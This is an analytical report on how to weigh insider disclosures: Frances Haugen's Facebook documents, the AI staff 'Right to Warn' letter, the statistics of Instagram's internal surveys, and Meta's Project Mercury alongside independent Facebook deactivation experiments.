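# Evidence of Realized Platform Harms and of Prospective AI Risk in Insider Disclosures

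## What platform and AI insiders have disclosed, and what it takes to check a claim

An insider disclosure is information about a company's conduct or products that a current or former employee makes public or gives to officials. Insiders at social media platforms have mostly released company records about harm that users were already suffering, while insiders at artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories have mostly given their own accounts of hurried safety work, what the newest systems can do, and disasters they think could follow. Outsiders can check some of these claims within weeks but may never be able to check others, which affects how much weight courts, legislators and ordinary readers can give them.

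Platform insiders tend to disclose harm that has already happened, while AI insiders tend to warn of future risk. The contrast is sharpest between the internal Facebook records that Frances Haugen released in 2021 and a June 2024 open letter in which current and former AI laboratory staff asked for the freedom to speak. But Haugen also made predictions, and AI insiders often report things that have already happened. In her U.S. Senate testimony, Haugen called the violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia "the opening chapters" of something far worse. AIWI's *Case Studies*, a collection by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, covers sixteen anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, most of them about past events. According to one, OpenAI cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. According to another, Elon Musk's xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the US clearing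 house for child sexual abuse material. AIWI worked from public reporting and did not ask the companies for their side, so these remain allegations.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook records

Haugen, a data scientist who had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp, joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. She gave up her anonymity in an October 2021 CBS News interview, *Whistleblower*, where she said that she lost trust in the company when it dissolved its Civic Integrity unit after the 2020 US election. Facebook said it had spread the unit's work across other teams. Before she left in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research because she wanted "enough that no one can question that this is real".

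The Wall Street Journal (2021) published the first stories in September, drawing on internal communications about teenage mental health, political discourse and human trafficking. Haugen also gave documents to Congress, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to BusinessWorld's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech*, the attorneys general of several states, including California, Vermont and Tennessee, also had some of the files. A consortium of almost twenty news outlets published its own stories based on the files from late October, according to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*.

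Frances Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, told CBS News why she took concerns about teenagers' mental health to a financial regulator, the SEC. He said that a listed company may not lie to its investors or withhold material information from them, and that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act forbids companies from stopping employees who share internal documents with the SEC. The complaints therefore compare Facebook's research with its executives' public statements. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* describes one that alleges chief executive Mark Zuckerberg misled Congress in March 2021 when he said he did not believe that his platform harmed children. To dispute his statement, the complaint quotes an internal one: "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

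Facebook first disputed how the research had been interpreted. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems, that some of the work drew on just 40 teenagers, and that none of it measured cause and effect. A few days later the company published two of the research decks with its own annotations, which confirmed that at least those slides were genuine but left the interpretation in dispute.

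After Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, Facebook challenged her standing. McGregor (2021), in *Mark Zuckerberg says he’s ‘proud of everything’ Facebook does*, quotes a spokeswoman as saying that Haugen had worked at Facebook for less than two years, had no direct reports, had never met with top executives, and had admitted more than six times under questioning that she had not worked on the subject at hand. Fortune (2021) accepted the point about her job but replied that the reports themselves came from people who had worked on child safety. That seems right as far as the research goes, because the value of a survey slide as evidence doesn't depend on who copied it. The objection has more force against Haugen's broader conclusion that Facebook consistently chose profit over safety, because that is a judgment about motives and partly concerns decisions made in meetings she did not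 attend.

Zuckerberg rejected that conclusion in a public post the same evening, writing, "That's just not true." Five years later, the post was in dispute in court. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar told a federal court in August 2026 that such denials were untrue. He had worked on safety at Meta (Facebook's later name) for eight years and dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times. Meta denies the allegations and never sued Haugen.

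### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. His refusal put at risk shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 17 May, Vox reported on the terms of these agreements, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity.

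The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) followed on 4 June. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The risks it names run from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to loss of control of autonomous systems and possibly human extinction. Its argument is about who holds the information. AI companies, the signatories wrote, know a good deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and they have only weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question are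 not yet subject to any regulation. So the letter asks companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through an employee's equity;
- to provide an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

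The signatories did not give records to anyone. They accepted that staff should not release confidential material unnecessarily and that, once there is an adequate way to raise concerns anonymously, staff should try it first.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record on safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Google declined to comment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Some observers thought the charges lacked specifics. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the accompanying New York Times article contained one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

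Later reporting supported the complaint more than the denial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet retelling a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and eventually confirmed the test.

Platformer suggested that the insiders gave so little detail because of confidentiality agreements. That is plausible but probably incomplete, since Haugen also took confidential records and risked a lawsuit. She had a regulator legally entitled to receive them. The letter's signatories argued that they had no such regulator for most of their concerns. A company that surveys its users also has records of their complaints, but the AI insiders were warning about events that had not happened and so could not be documented. At most, an AI insider could have copied a test result or a warning that managers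 overruled.

### How companies produce the evidence

A realized harm is an injury or loss that has happened to someone. A prospective risk is a harm that has not happened but someone considers possible or likely. Companies use different methods to study the two.

An internal survey is a company's own questionnaire to its users. Raychoudhury describes one in which Facebook asked 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers about their feelings over the past month, and asked those who reported suicidal thoughts whether the feeling had started on Instagram. Researchers can use such a survey to count how many people report a problem and to learn what respondents believe caused it, but not to establish the cause.

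A randomized experiment tests causes directly. The researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and changes one thing for one group, such as how a feed ranks posts. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference in mood that is too large to be luck comes from the change. In a deactivation experiment, one group stops using the service altogether. Small trials can miss moderate effects, and even large ones will usually miss very rare harms such as suicide.

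Facebook's staff also ran tests without human subjects. In one study quoted in the SEC complaints, they created new accounts that followed well-known conservative pages, and within two days the software was recommending conspiracy content. This shows what the software recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people who see them.

An AI laboratory's capability evaluation resembles that test-account study. It tests what a model can do on a defined task under stated conditions, such as which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are switched on. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a more skilled tester or better tools.

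Developers report such tests in a system card, which they write and publish with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. They decide what the card includes. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. Because a framework puts the required steps in writing, it is possible to say that a company skipped one. Microsoft, for instance, has described capability thresholds, agreed with OpenAI, that trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release. If a model reaches one of those thresholds, releasing it without the review is a breach even if no one is harmed.

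### Seven kinds of claim

Insiders' statements mix claims that need quite different proof. The table separates seven of them.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm occurred | Medical, police or school records; identified victims; a survey with a sound sample | Records that show no such injury; a count that rests on the wrong group of people | Doctors, police, journalists, academic researchers |
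| The product caused it | A randomized experiment; for a single victim, detailed logs and no better explanation | A large, well-run experiment with no meaningful difference between the groups | Researchers who can recruit users; only the company can freely vary the product itself |
| The company knew | Dated records of the finding, with the names of those who received it | Records that date the finding after the decision in question | Courts and regulators that can compel documents; anyone to whom an insider gives them |
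| The company said otherwise | A public statement that contradicts an earlier internal record on the same question | Proof that statement and record measure different things, or that the company had disclosed the finding | Anyone, for the public half; holders of documents, for the internal half |
| A safety step was skipped | A written rule that required the step, and a launch record without it | A dated record of the completed step, or proof that no rule required it | Regulators, auditors, business partners |
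| A system can do something dangerous | A repeatable test in which it does so | Nothing conclusively; repeated failure under skilled testers makes the claim less likely | Outside evaluators and government institutes with access to the model; independent researchers, once it is public |
| A catastrophe will or may follow | The event itself | The passing of a stated deadline; nothing, if the claim is an undated "may" | Nobody at the time; anyone afterwards |

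Platforms were weakest in 2021 on outside verification. Haugen (2021) said in *Statement of Frances Haugen* that independent scientists could test filtered cigarettes and disprove tobacco companies' claims about them, but nobody outside Facebook could examine how it chose what to show each user.

Haugen's central charge, that Facebook's products harm children and that the company hid it, contains four of the claims in the table. The documents were strongest as evidence of what the company knew, since a dated slide proves that somebody there had the finding. They were weaker as evidence that the products caused harm, for the reason Raychoudhury gave. The SEC complaints largely avoided that weakness, because Haugen's lawyers did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular girl ill to show that executives had misled investors.

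A public statement contradicts an internal one only if both measure the same thing. One internal study that Haugen copied estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. After her interview, a Facebook vice president, Guy Rosen, replied that the prevalence of hate speech on the platform was 0.05%. The internal figure is the share of hate speech that Facebook acts on, while Rosen's is the share of content views that are views of hate speech, about five in every 10,000. A platform could act on only one hateful post in twenty and still have hate speech make up only one view in 2,000, if such posts are rare or few people see them. Both numbers may therefore well be true. It is fair to ask whether publicising only the flattering one was misleading, but that is a separate question from whether the two contradict each other.

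The Right to Warn letter also contains more than one kind of claim. Its warning about extinction has no date or probability, so no event could count against it. The warning could still be correct, but a reader who accepts it is relying on the signatories' judgment. A regulator with the power to demand documents could test the letter's claim that companies withhold important safety information from the public. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing was narrower still, concerning one product, one test and one board that should have reviewed it. Microsoft confirmed that the test had taken place, but this could not establish whether the model was dangerous.

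Most of these checks also require that the records still exist. Jason Sattizahn, who spent more than six years at Meta, was among the insiders who alleged in a Washington Post report that the company had erased data on child grooming in its virtual reality products. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta's response to the report was "dishonest, at best". If the allegation is true, investigators will have to rely largely on the memory of the people who collected the erased data to learn what it contained.

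## Platforms' internal user surveys and what their numbers mean

The most quoted numbers in the Facebook records come from two slide decks about Instagram that company researchers shared with colleagues in October and November 2019. When Facebook published the decks two years later, during a public dispute, it added comments explaining how the researchers arrived at their percentages. The comments give only the company's side, but readers can check much of the arithmetic.

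### The two Instagram decks

The October deck, *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive*, covers the United States and Britain. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (Marsden, 2021), a psychologist's collection of the leaked slides, lists 40 face-to-face interviews with users aged 13 to 17, eight follow-up video calls and an online survey with 2,503 responses. (Raychoudhury gives a slightly higher raw count of 2,605.) The researchers chose interviewees who had reported negative experiences. According to Facebook, they drew the survey sample from Instagram accounts with a current email address, so there was no comparison group of teenagers who didn't use Instagram.

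On one slide from the interviews, the researchers wrote that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that "this reaction was unprompted". But the interviewers' guide, which Facebook quotes in its comments, included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Some teenagers may have raised the subject before the interviewer asked about it, but the slide is still weak evidence of what teenagers in general would say unprompted.

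The November deck is about what the researchers called "hard life moments". Marsden gives the sample as 22,410 users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains the procedure. For each user, the researchers picked six experiences at random from a list of 22 and asked whether the user had had each one, anywhere, in the past 30 days. Anyone who said yes at least once got further questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The five possible answers ranged from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", and the researchers merged them into three.

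### One in three teenage girls

This deck is the source of the line about making body image issues worse for one in three teen girls. The line covers only girls who had already reported a body image problem. Of these, 22% said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference, leaving 32.5% who said it made things worse. DIGIT's report on the leak quoted a sentence with the same condition, in which 32% of teen girls described Instagram's effect on them "when they felt bad".

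If a share q of all teenage girls had a body image problem that month, then 0.32 × q of all girls said Instagram made it worse. That is about 10% of all girls if q is 30%, and 16% if q is 50%. It reaches about one in three only if every girl had the problem. The slide's title is more ambiguous than false, since a problem can only get worse for a girl who already has it, but many readers took it to mean a third of all girls.

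Sample size is a more serious weakness. Fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over six countries, answered the body image questions. Even with a perfect random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 32.5% figure would be at least 7 points either way. The gap between the girls who said "worse" and those who said "better" is about 10 points, which could be due to chance with so few respondents.

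Facebook also points out that the researchers did not adjust for how the survey assigned questions. A girl whose only problem was body image always got the body image questions, while a girl who also had three other problems had perhaps a one in four chance of getting them. The sample therefore contained too few girls with several problems. If those girls were also the most likely to say that Instagram made things worse, the true figure among girls with body image problems would be higher than 32%.

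### Suicidal thoughts

The figures on suicidal thoughts come from a question in the October survey about which bad feelings from the past month had started on Instagram. The slide showed 6% for the United States and 13% for Britain, which the Wall Street Journal reported as shares of only those teenagers who had suicidal thoughts.

Facebook replied that the researchers had left out everyone who said none of their problems started on Instagram, and that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. The researchers had also left out everyone who reported no problems. Only 16 respondents in the whole survey had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

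Of the 2,605 teenagers surveyed, 16 had suicidal thoughts that they traced to Instagram. That is 0.6% of the whole group, which Facebook rounds up to 1%. This figure equals the share of all the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts multiplied by the share of those who traced the thoughts to Instagram. If Facebook is right about the doubling, the second share was closer to 3% in the United States and 6 or 7% in Britain.

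Someone designing help for suicidal teenagers would want r, while someone estimating the harm across all of Instagram's teenage users would want s × r. Sixteen people are too few to measure either well. If the sample were representative, which Facebook says it was not, a rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 teenagers in every million.

The company's reassuring figures have the same weaknesses as the alarming ones. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt, and that 38% of girls with suicidal thoughts or self-harm said it made things better. These numbers appear to come from the November survey, in which fewer than 200 people of any age answered the questions about suicide and self-injury.

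### The BEEF survey

Arturo Béjar, the former safety executive who testified against Meta in August 2026, returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. Much of his case relies on a far larger survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked about specific events rather than mental health in general. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group CCDH, which obtained a copy of the survey, puts the sample at almost 240,000 Instagram users.

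Instagram's researchers described the method of the BEEF survey in slides that became an exhibit in a federal lawsuit in January 2024. They collected answers from 27 June to 8 July 2021. Each user got five questions picked at random from a set of 22, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Users could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". People often remember events as more recent than they were, so the separate answer for older events should have helped keep them out of the seven-day count. On average, about 55,000 people answered each question, so the BEEF results don't have the small-sample problem of the 2019 decks.

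In October 2021 Béjar emailed the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives. Béjar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, recalls telling them that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, only 1% of those reported it, and only 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience each week, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed.

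The 51% is less alarming than it sounds, because the 22 questions also asked about seeing too many advertisements, a crashing app and a lost password. CCDH calls all of these "harms" in reporting that 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 experienced at least one in a week. The figures for individual questions are much better evidence.

The table gives four of them. The early figures for ages 13 to 15 come from Béjar's email. The later ones come from his testimony, the court exhibit, a statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal, and a deposition by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, records the statement, and DZRH's *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* describes the deposition. The figures for all ages come from CCDH.

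| Experience on Instagram | Ages 13–15, early figure | Ages 13–15, later figure | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% | 11.9% |
| Was the target of bullying | 21.8% | 11% (girls 8.6%, boys 14.4%) | – |
| Felt worse because of other people's posts | 39.4% | Girls 27.4%, boys 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | – | About 8% | 6.7% |

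The research team withdrew its 24.4% figure for sexual advances and cut it almost in half, to about one teenager in eight. Béjar gave the revised figure under oath.

The researchers asked for users' ages last, and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. Users who reported a bad experience first had to answer several questions about it, while those who reported none went straight to the age question. If users with bad experiences quit more often, the age tables include too few of them, and the true rates for young teenagers are somewhat higher.

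In follow-up answers, 68.6% of the users who had received an advance in the past week said it happened in private messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger. These users had received an average of three or four advances that week, according to CCDH.

### How a survey and a prevalence figure can both be right

Béjar complained that Meta responds to reports of harm by talking about "prevalence", the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. At Béjar's hearing, Blumenthal contrasted Facebook's statement that bullying made up 0.08% of content with the internal finding that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 were targets of bullying every week. He accused the company of hiding risk. More than two dozen state attorneys general make a similar charge in court and call the survey a "conflicting view", according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025).

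A low share of harmful views doesn't have to conflict with a high share of users who see harmful content. Suppose that 0.05% of views are of harmful content and that each user sees 500 items a week, each with the same independent chance of being harmful. The chance that all 500 are harmless is 0.9995^500, or about 78%, so about 22% of users would see at least one harmful item in a given week. The platform could still truthfully report that only one view in 2,000 was harmful.

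This calculation assumes that every item carries the same risk for every user and that seeing one harmful item doesn't make the next more likely. Recommendation software breaks that assumption because it selects posts partly by what a person has looked at before. A thousand users who see 500 items each will have 250 harmful views between them. If each of those views goes to a different person, 25% of the users are exposed, the maximum possible. If ten people see 25 harmful items each, only 1% are exposed, but much more heavily. In the extreme case, one user in 2,000 sees only harmful content and everyone else sees none.

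A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that anywhere from one user in 2,000 to one in four saw the content. It doesn't show whether many people saw one bad post or a few saw hundreds, and that difference may matter most for content such as self-harm posts.

Bad experiences in the BEEF survey seem to cluster in this way. If 13% of young teenagers received unwanted advances each week, independently of earlier weeks, about 43% would have received at least one within four weeks. But Blumenthal, who gave no time limit, put the share who reported receiving advances at just over a quarter. If his figure came from the same survey, many of the same teenagers were receiving advances week after week.

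CCDH reports that 25.3% of Instagram users in the survey had seen hate directed at someone in the past week, typically three or four times. That is an average of about 0.9 sightings per user. If 0.05% of the items users viewed were hate speech, which was Facebook's prevalence figure for its main platform, a user would have to view about 1,800 items a week, or some 250 a day, to reach that average. An active user could plausibly view that many, so the survey result and the prevalence figure may be compatible.

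User surveys and prevalence figures also measure different things, and this difference is harder to adjust for. Prevalence covers only content that breaks the company's rules. Béjar testified that when he ran Facebook's safety tools before 2015, well over 90% of the issues users reported broke no rule. A prevalence figure for posts will also miss most sexual advances, because they arrive in private messages. ChannelNews' *Court Documents Reveal Teen Exposure To Explicit Content On Instagram* reports Mosseri's explanation that many of the explicit images in the survey also came through private messages, which are difficult to monitor because users expect them to stay confidential. That is a fair reason not to scan messages, but it is also a reason to survey recipients, since the company has few other ways to find out what they receive.

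### What self-report can and cannot establish

Claims Journal (2026) reports that Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his deposition, where he was questioned about another BEEF result, that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity on Instagram. His objection is too broad. Only the person who received an advance or an image can know whether it was unwanted. People can misremember dates and misjudge what counts as discrimination, and some teenagers give joke answers, but these errors could not plausibly make a negligible problem appear to affect one teenager in eight. A large survey with a short recall window is good evidence of what happens to users, roughly how often, and to whom.

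A user's own account is poor evidence of cause. A girl who says that Instagram made her feel worse about her body is comparing her month with a month without Instagram, which she hasn't lived through. Facebook's researchers often wrote as if they had measured Instagram's effect. On one slide, quoted in Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*, they wrote that a user's "downward spiral is exacerbated by our platform". Later, in 2021, the company called some of its researchers' causal language "myopic", a criticism that was self-serving but correct.

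Marsden, an academic critic, described the leaked studies as opinion polls that provide no evidence of Instagram's impact on teenagers' mental health. Candice Odgers, a psychologist whom Feifer quotes in the newsletter *One Thing Better*, worked on a 2020 study in which researchers asked teenagers whether social media or their phones harmed their mental health. Most said yes, but when the researchers compared the teenagers' actual use with objective measures, they found little or no connection. One explanation is that teenagers repeat what they have heard from adults and the news.

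Odgers's result is a good reason not to take teenagers' theories about their own unhappiness at face value. But she and her colleagues measured the average across a population, so the result doesn't show that the harm is imaginary. If Instagram leaves some teenagers worse off and about as many better off, the average will hardly change. The body image answers roughly fit that pattern, with 32.5% of the girls saying worse and 22% saying better. The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024) describes similar results in the wider research, where the effects seem to depend a lot on the person. A finding about overall use and mental health also isn't evidence about whether strangers are propositioning 14-year-olds.

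Researchers can remove one weakness of self-report by checking what users saw. In a later internal study, Meta's staff compared teenagers' answers about their bodies with the posts Instagram had shown them. PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences* reports that 27% of the posts shown to teenagers who felt bad about themselves were of kinds Meta classes as mature, risky or harmful, against 13.6% for the others. The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools caught only a small fraction of potentially sensitive material, which is another reason for caution about any harm figure that relies on automated detection. As Meta emphasised, the comparison does not show whether the posts made teenagers feel worse, since those who already feel bad about their bodies may go looking for such posts.

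A company can get better evidence of cause by surveying two groups that it has treated differently. The BEEF researchers did this on a small scale, putting many of their questions to both ordinary users and a holdout group, from which Instagram had withheld the safety and well-being teams' recent changes. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing violent images than the holdout group, which suggests that the changes had helped, but they also reported more worries about data privacy. This comparison tests the effect of only a few months of changes. Measuring the effect of Instagram itself requires a deactivation experiment, such as Project Mercury, Meta's study of Facebook.

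## Platforms' internal experiments and the question of cause

In Project Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook and recorded how they felt. Unlike the Instagram surveys, such a study can in principle show that the product itself changes people's mood. Lawyers suing Meta described the results in a court filing in November 2025, and Meta replied that the method was flawed. Meta has not published the study, but outside researchers have run larger experiments on the same question.

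### Random assignment and expectations

Suppose a survey finds that people who have quit Facebook are happier than people who still use it. Quitting may explain part of the difference. The rest would have existed anyway, for instance because lonely people spend more evenings on Facebook. A survey can't reliably separate the two, but if researchers choose at random who quits, the groups differ only by chance beforehand.

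Random assignment does not remove the effect of expectations. In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but people who quit an app know they have quit. "We don't have a sugar pill for Facebook," the economist Matthew Gentzkow said in Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024). A participant who has read that social media causes depression may feel better after quitting because they expect to, or may report what the researchers seem to want to hear. Someone who dreads losing touch with friends may feel worse because they expect to.

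Such an experiment therefore measures both the effect of not using the app and the effect of knowing that one has stopped. The combined effect is useful to someone deciding whether to quit, who will also know they have stopped, but a court deciding whether Facebook injured its users needs the first effect alone. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants beforehand what they expect, or by giving the comparison group a short break as well, but they can't eliminate it.

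### Project Mercury

Meta's researchers designed the study in late 2019, according to *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The researchers planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with a group who carried on as usual, using surveys, activity logs from the two apps and data on smartphone use. Besides well-being, they wanted to study political polarisation, news consumption and everyday social contact. They considered their design "of much higher quality" than earlier outside research.

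The researchers ran pilot tests first. In slides that the lawyers date to September 2020, they reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta halted the project and said in an internal document that it did so because "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers.

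Some staff were unconvinced. One wrote that "the nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning". Another employee worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, people would compare it with the tobacco companies, which had hidden their own evidence that "cigs were bad".

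Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed. He later called the work a "pilot" within a larger piece of research. In posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, he said the study found only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped", which attributes the result to participants' expectations.

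### How much of the study is public

The plaintiffs' lawyers quote only short passages from the slides and messages, and they chose those passages to win a case. They also added their own descriptions, including "to Meta's disappointment", a phrase that several news outlets repeated but that is not a quotation from a Meta document. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reported that staff had "assured" Clegg that the findings were valid. The brief instead quotes a question from Clegg, which suggests that he doubted the company's explanation but not that he had rejected it.

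The plaintiffs' brief gives no sample size, effect size or margin of error for the pilot. The lawyers describe a comparison group planned for the full study, but describe none for the pilot. If everyone in the pilot took a break and the researchers only compared their mood before and after, the result would be weak evidence of cause. The employee who called the impact "causal" presumably knew of a proper comparison group, but the employee's use of that word is only indirect evidence that one existed.

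Most of the underlying documents were still not public in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Meta had asked the court to strike them, though Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that other Meta records have since become public.

The lawyers also cite a December 2020 memo in which a Meta data scientist mentioned an experiment that "found that a 1-month break from Facebook improved self-reported wellbeing". The data scientist more likely meant an academic study published that year, which had tested a four-week break, than a second company experiment or the full version of Mercury.

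The plaintiffs filed the brief to stop the court from ending the case before trial. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the court refused to end it for one of the districts, Breathitt County. Such a ruling means a jury should decide the dispute, but it doesn't validate the pilot's findings.

### The independent experiments

Hunt Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists ran the 2020 academic study. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises how they randomly assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family and watching television. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores usually spread around the average). They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

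Before the 2020 US presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues ran a much larger pair of experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They assigned more than a quarter of each group to deactivate for six weeks, for $150, and the rest to deactivate for only the first week, for $25. Only people willing to accept either offer took part, so the study estimates the effect of five more weeks off the platform for that group.

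Participants who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 0.03 or 0.04 in a study this large, so the Facebook result is fairly secure and the Instagram result less so.

| Experiment | Length of break | Comparison group | Participants | Improvement in mood or well-being |
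|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury pilot, Facebook | 1 week | Not public | Not public | Reported, but size not public |
| 2020 academic study, Facebook | 4 weeks | No break | 1,661 | About 0.09 standard deviations |
| 2025 paper, Facebook | 6 weeks | 1-week break | 19,857 | 0.060 standard deviations |
| 2025 paper, Instagram | 6 weeks | 1-week break | 15,585 | 0.041 standard deviations |

These results make the direction of Mercury's finding more credible, but they don't refute Meta's objection, because the participants in these studies also knew that they had quit. In the 2025 paper, the Facebook effect comes from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, which is modest evidence that expectations aren't the whole explanation. If a general belief that social media is bad caused the improvement, it would have to work on different people for each app. That is possible, and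 the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, so the pattern may not hold up.

Stone's description of the pilot is also compatible with real harm. Even if only people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving, they may have thought so because Facebook was making them unhappy. Meta would need to show that their beliefs came from the news rather than their own experience.

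The independent studies also show how large an experiment must be to detect effects of this size. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which applies the same design to AI use, reports recruiting 625 people to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect of 0.06, a fifth as large, would take 25 times as many people, or more than 15,000. Unless Mercury's pilot was unusually large, it either found a much bigger effect than the later study or reported differences that could easily have been due to chance.

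### Was Meta right to stop?

Expectation effects are a sound scientific objection to the pilot but a weak reason to abandon the project. Meta's researchers must have known from the start that participants would notice they had quit Facebook. They could have measured participants' expectations or changed the comparison group, and then continued.

Meta did, however, take part in a study with a different comparison group. The election experiments began on 23 September 2020, the same month the Mercury slides are dated. Academics and Meta's own researchers designed them together, and neither the researchers nor the company could restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The resulting paper on mood had 27 co-authors, eight of whom worked for Meta (Reason, 2025). The charge that Meta buried research therefore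 fits the pilot better than the company's deactivation research as a whole, although the findings on mood did not appear until April 2025.

Outsiders can examine the joint study much more closely because Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) published their analysis code as *Code for "The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram"*. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst defended the opposite policy before a Tennessee jury. He said the company should keep its user research internal because outsiders had "misinterpreted and misrepresented" it after a famous leak. The dispute over the 2019 Instagram slides gives his argument some support. But secrecy has made misinterpretation of Mercury more likely, since readers have little besides the sentences that Meta's opponents selected.

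### What an effect of 0.06 means

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations is very small for one person. If scores follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who quit and one who did not, the person who quit would have the better score about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if quitting had no effect.

The same shift can matter more across a population. Suppose that the worst-scoring 10% of people are in serious difficulty, and that everyone's score improves by 0.06 standard deviations. The share below the old cut-off would fall to about 9%, or about 10,000 fewer people in every million. This example is hypothetical, as the study measured scores on an index and did not diagnose anyone.

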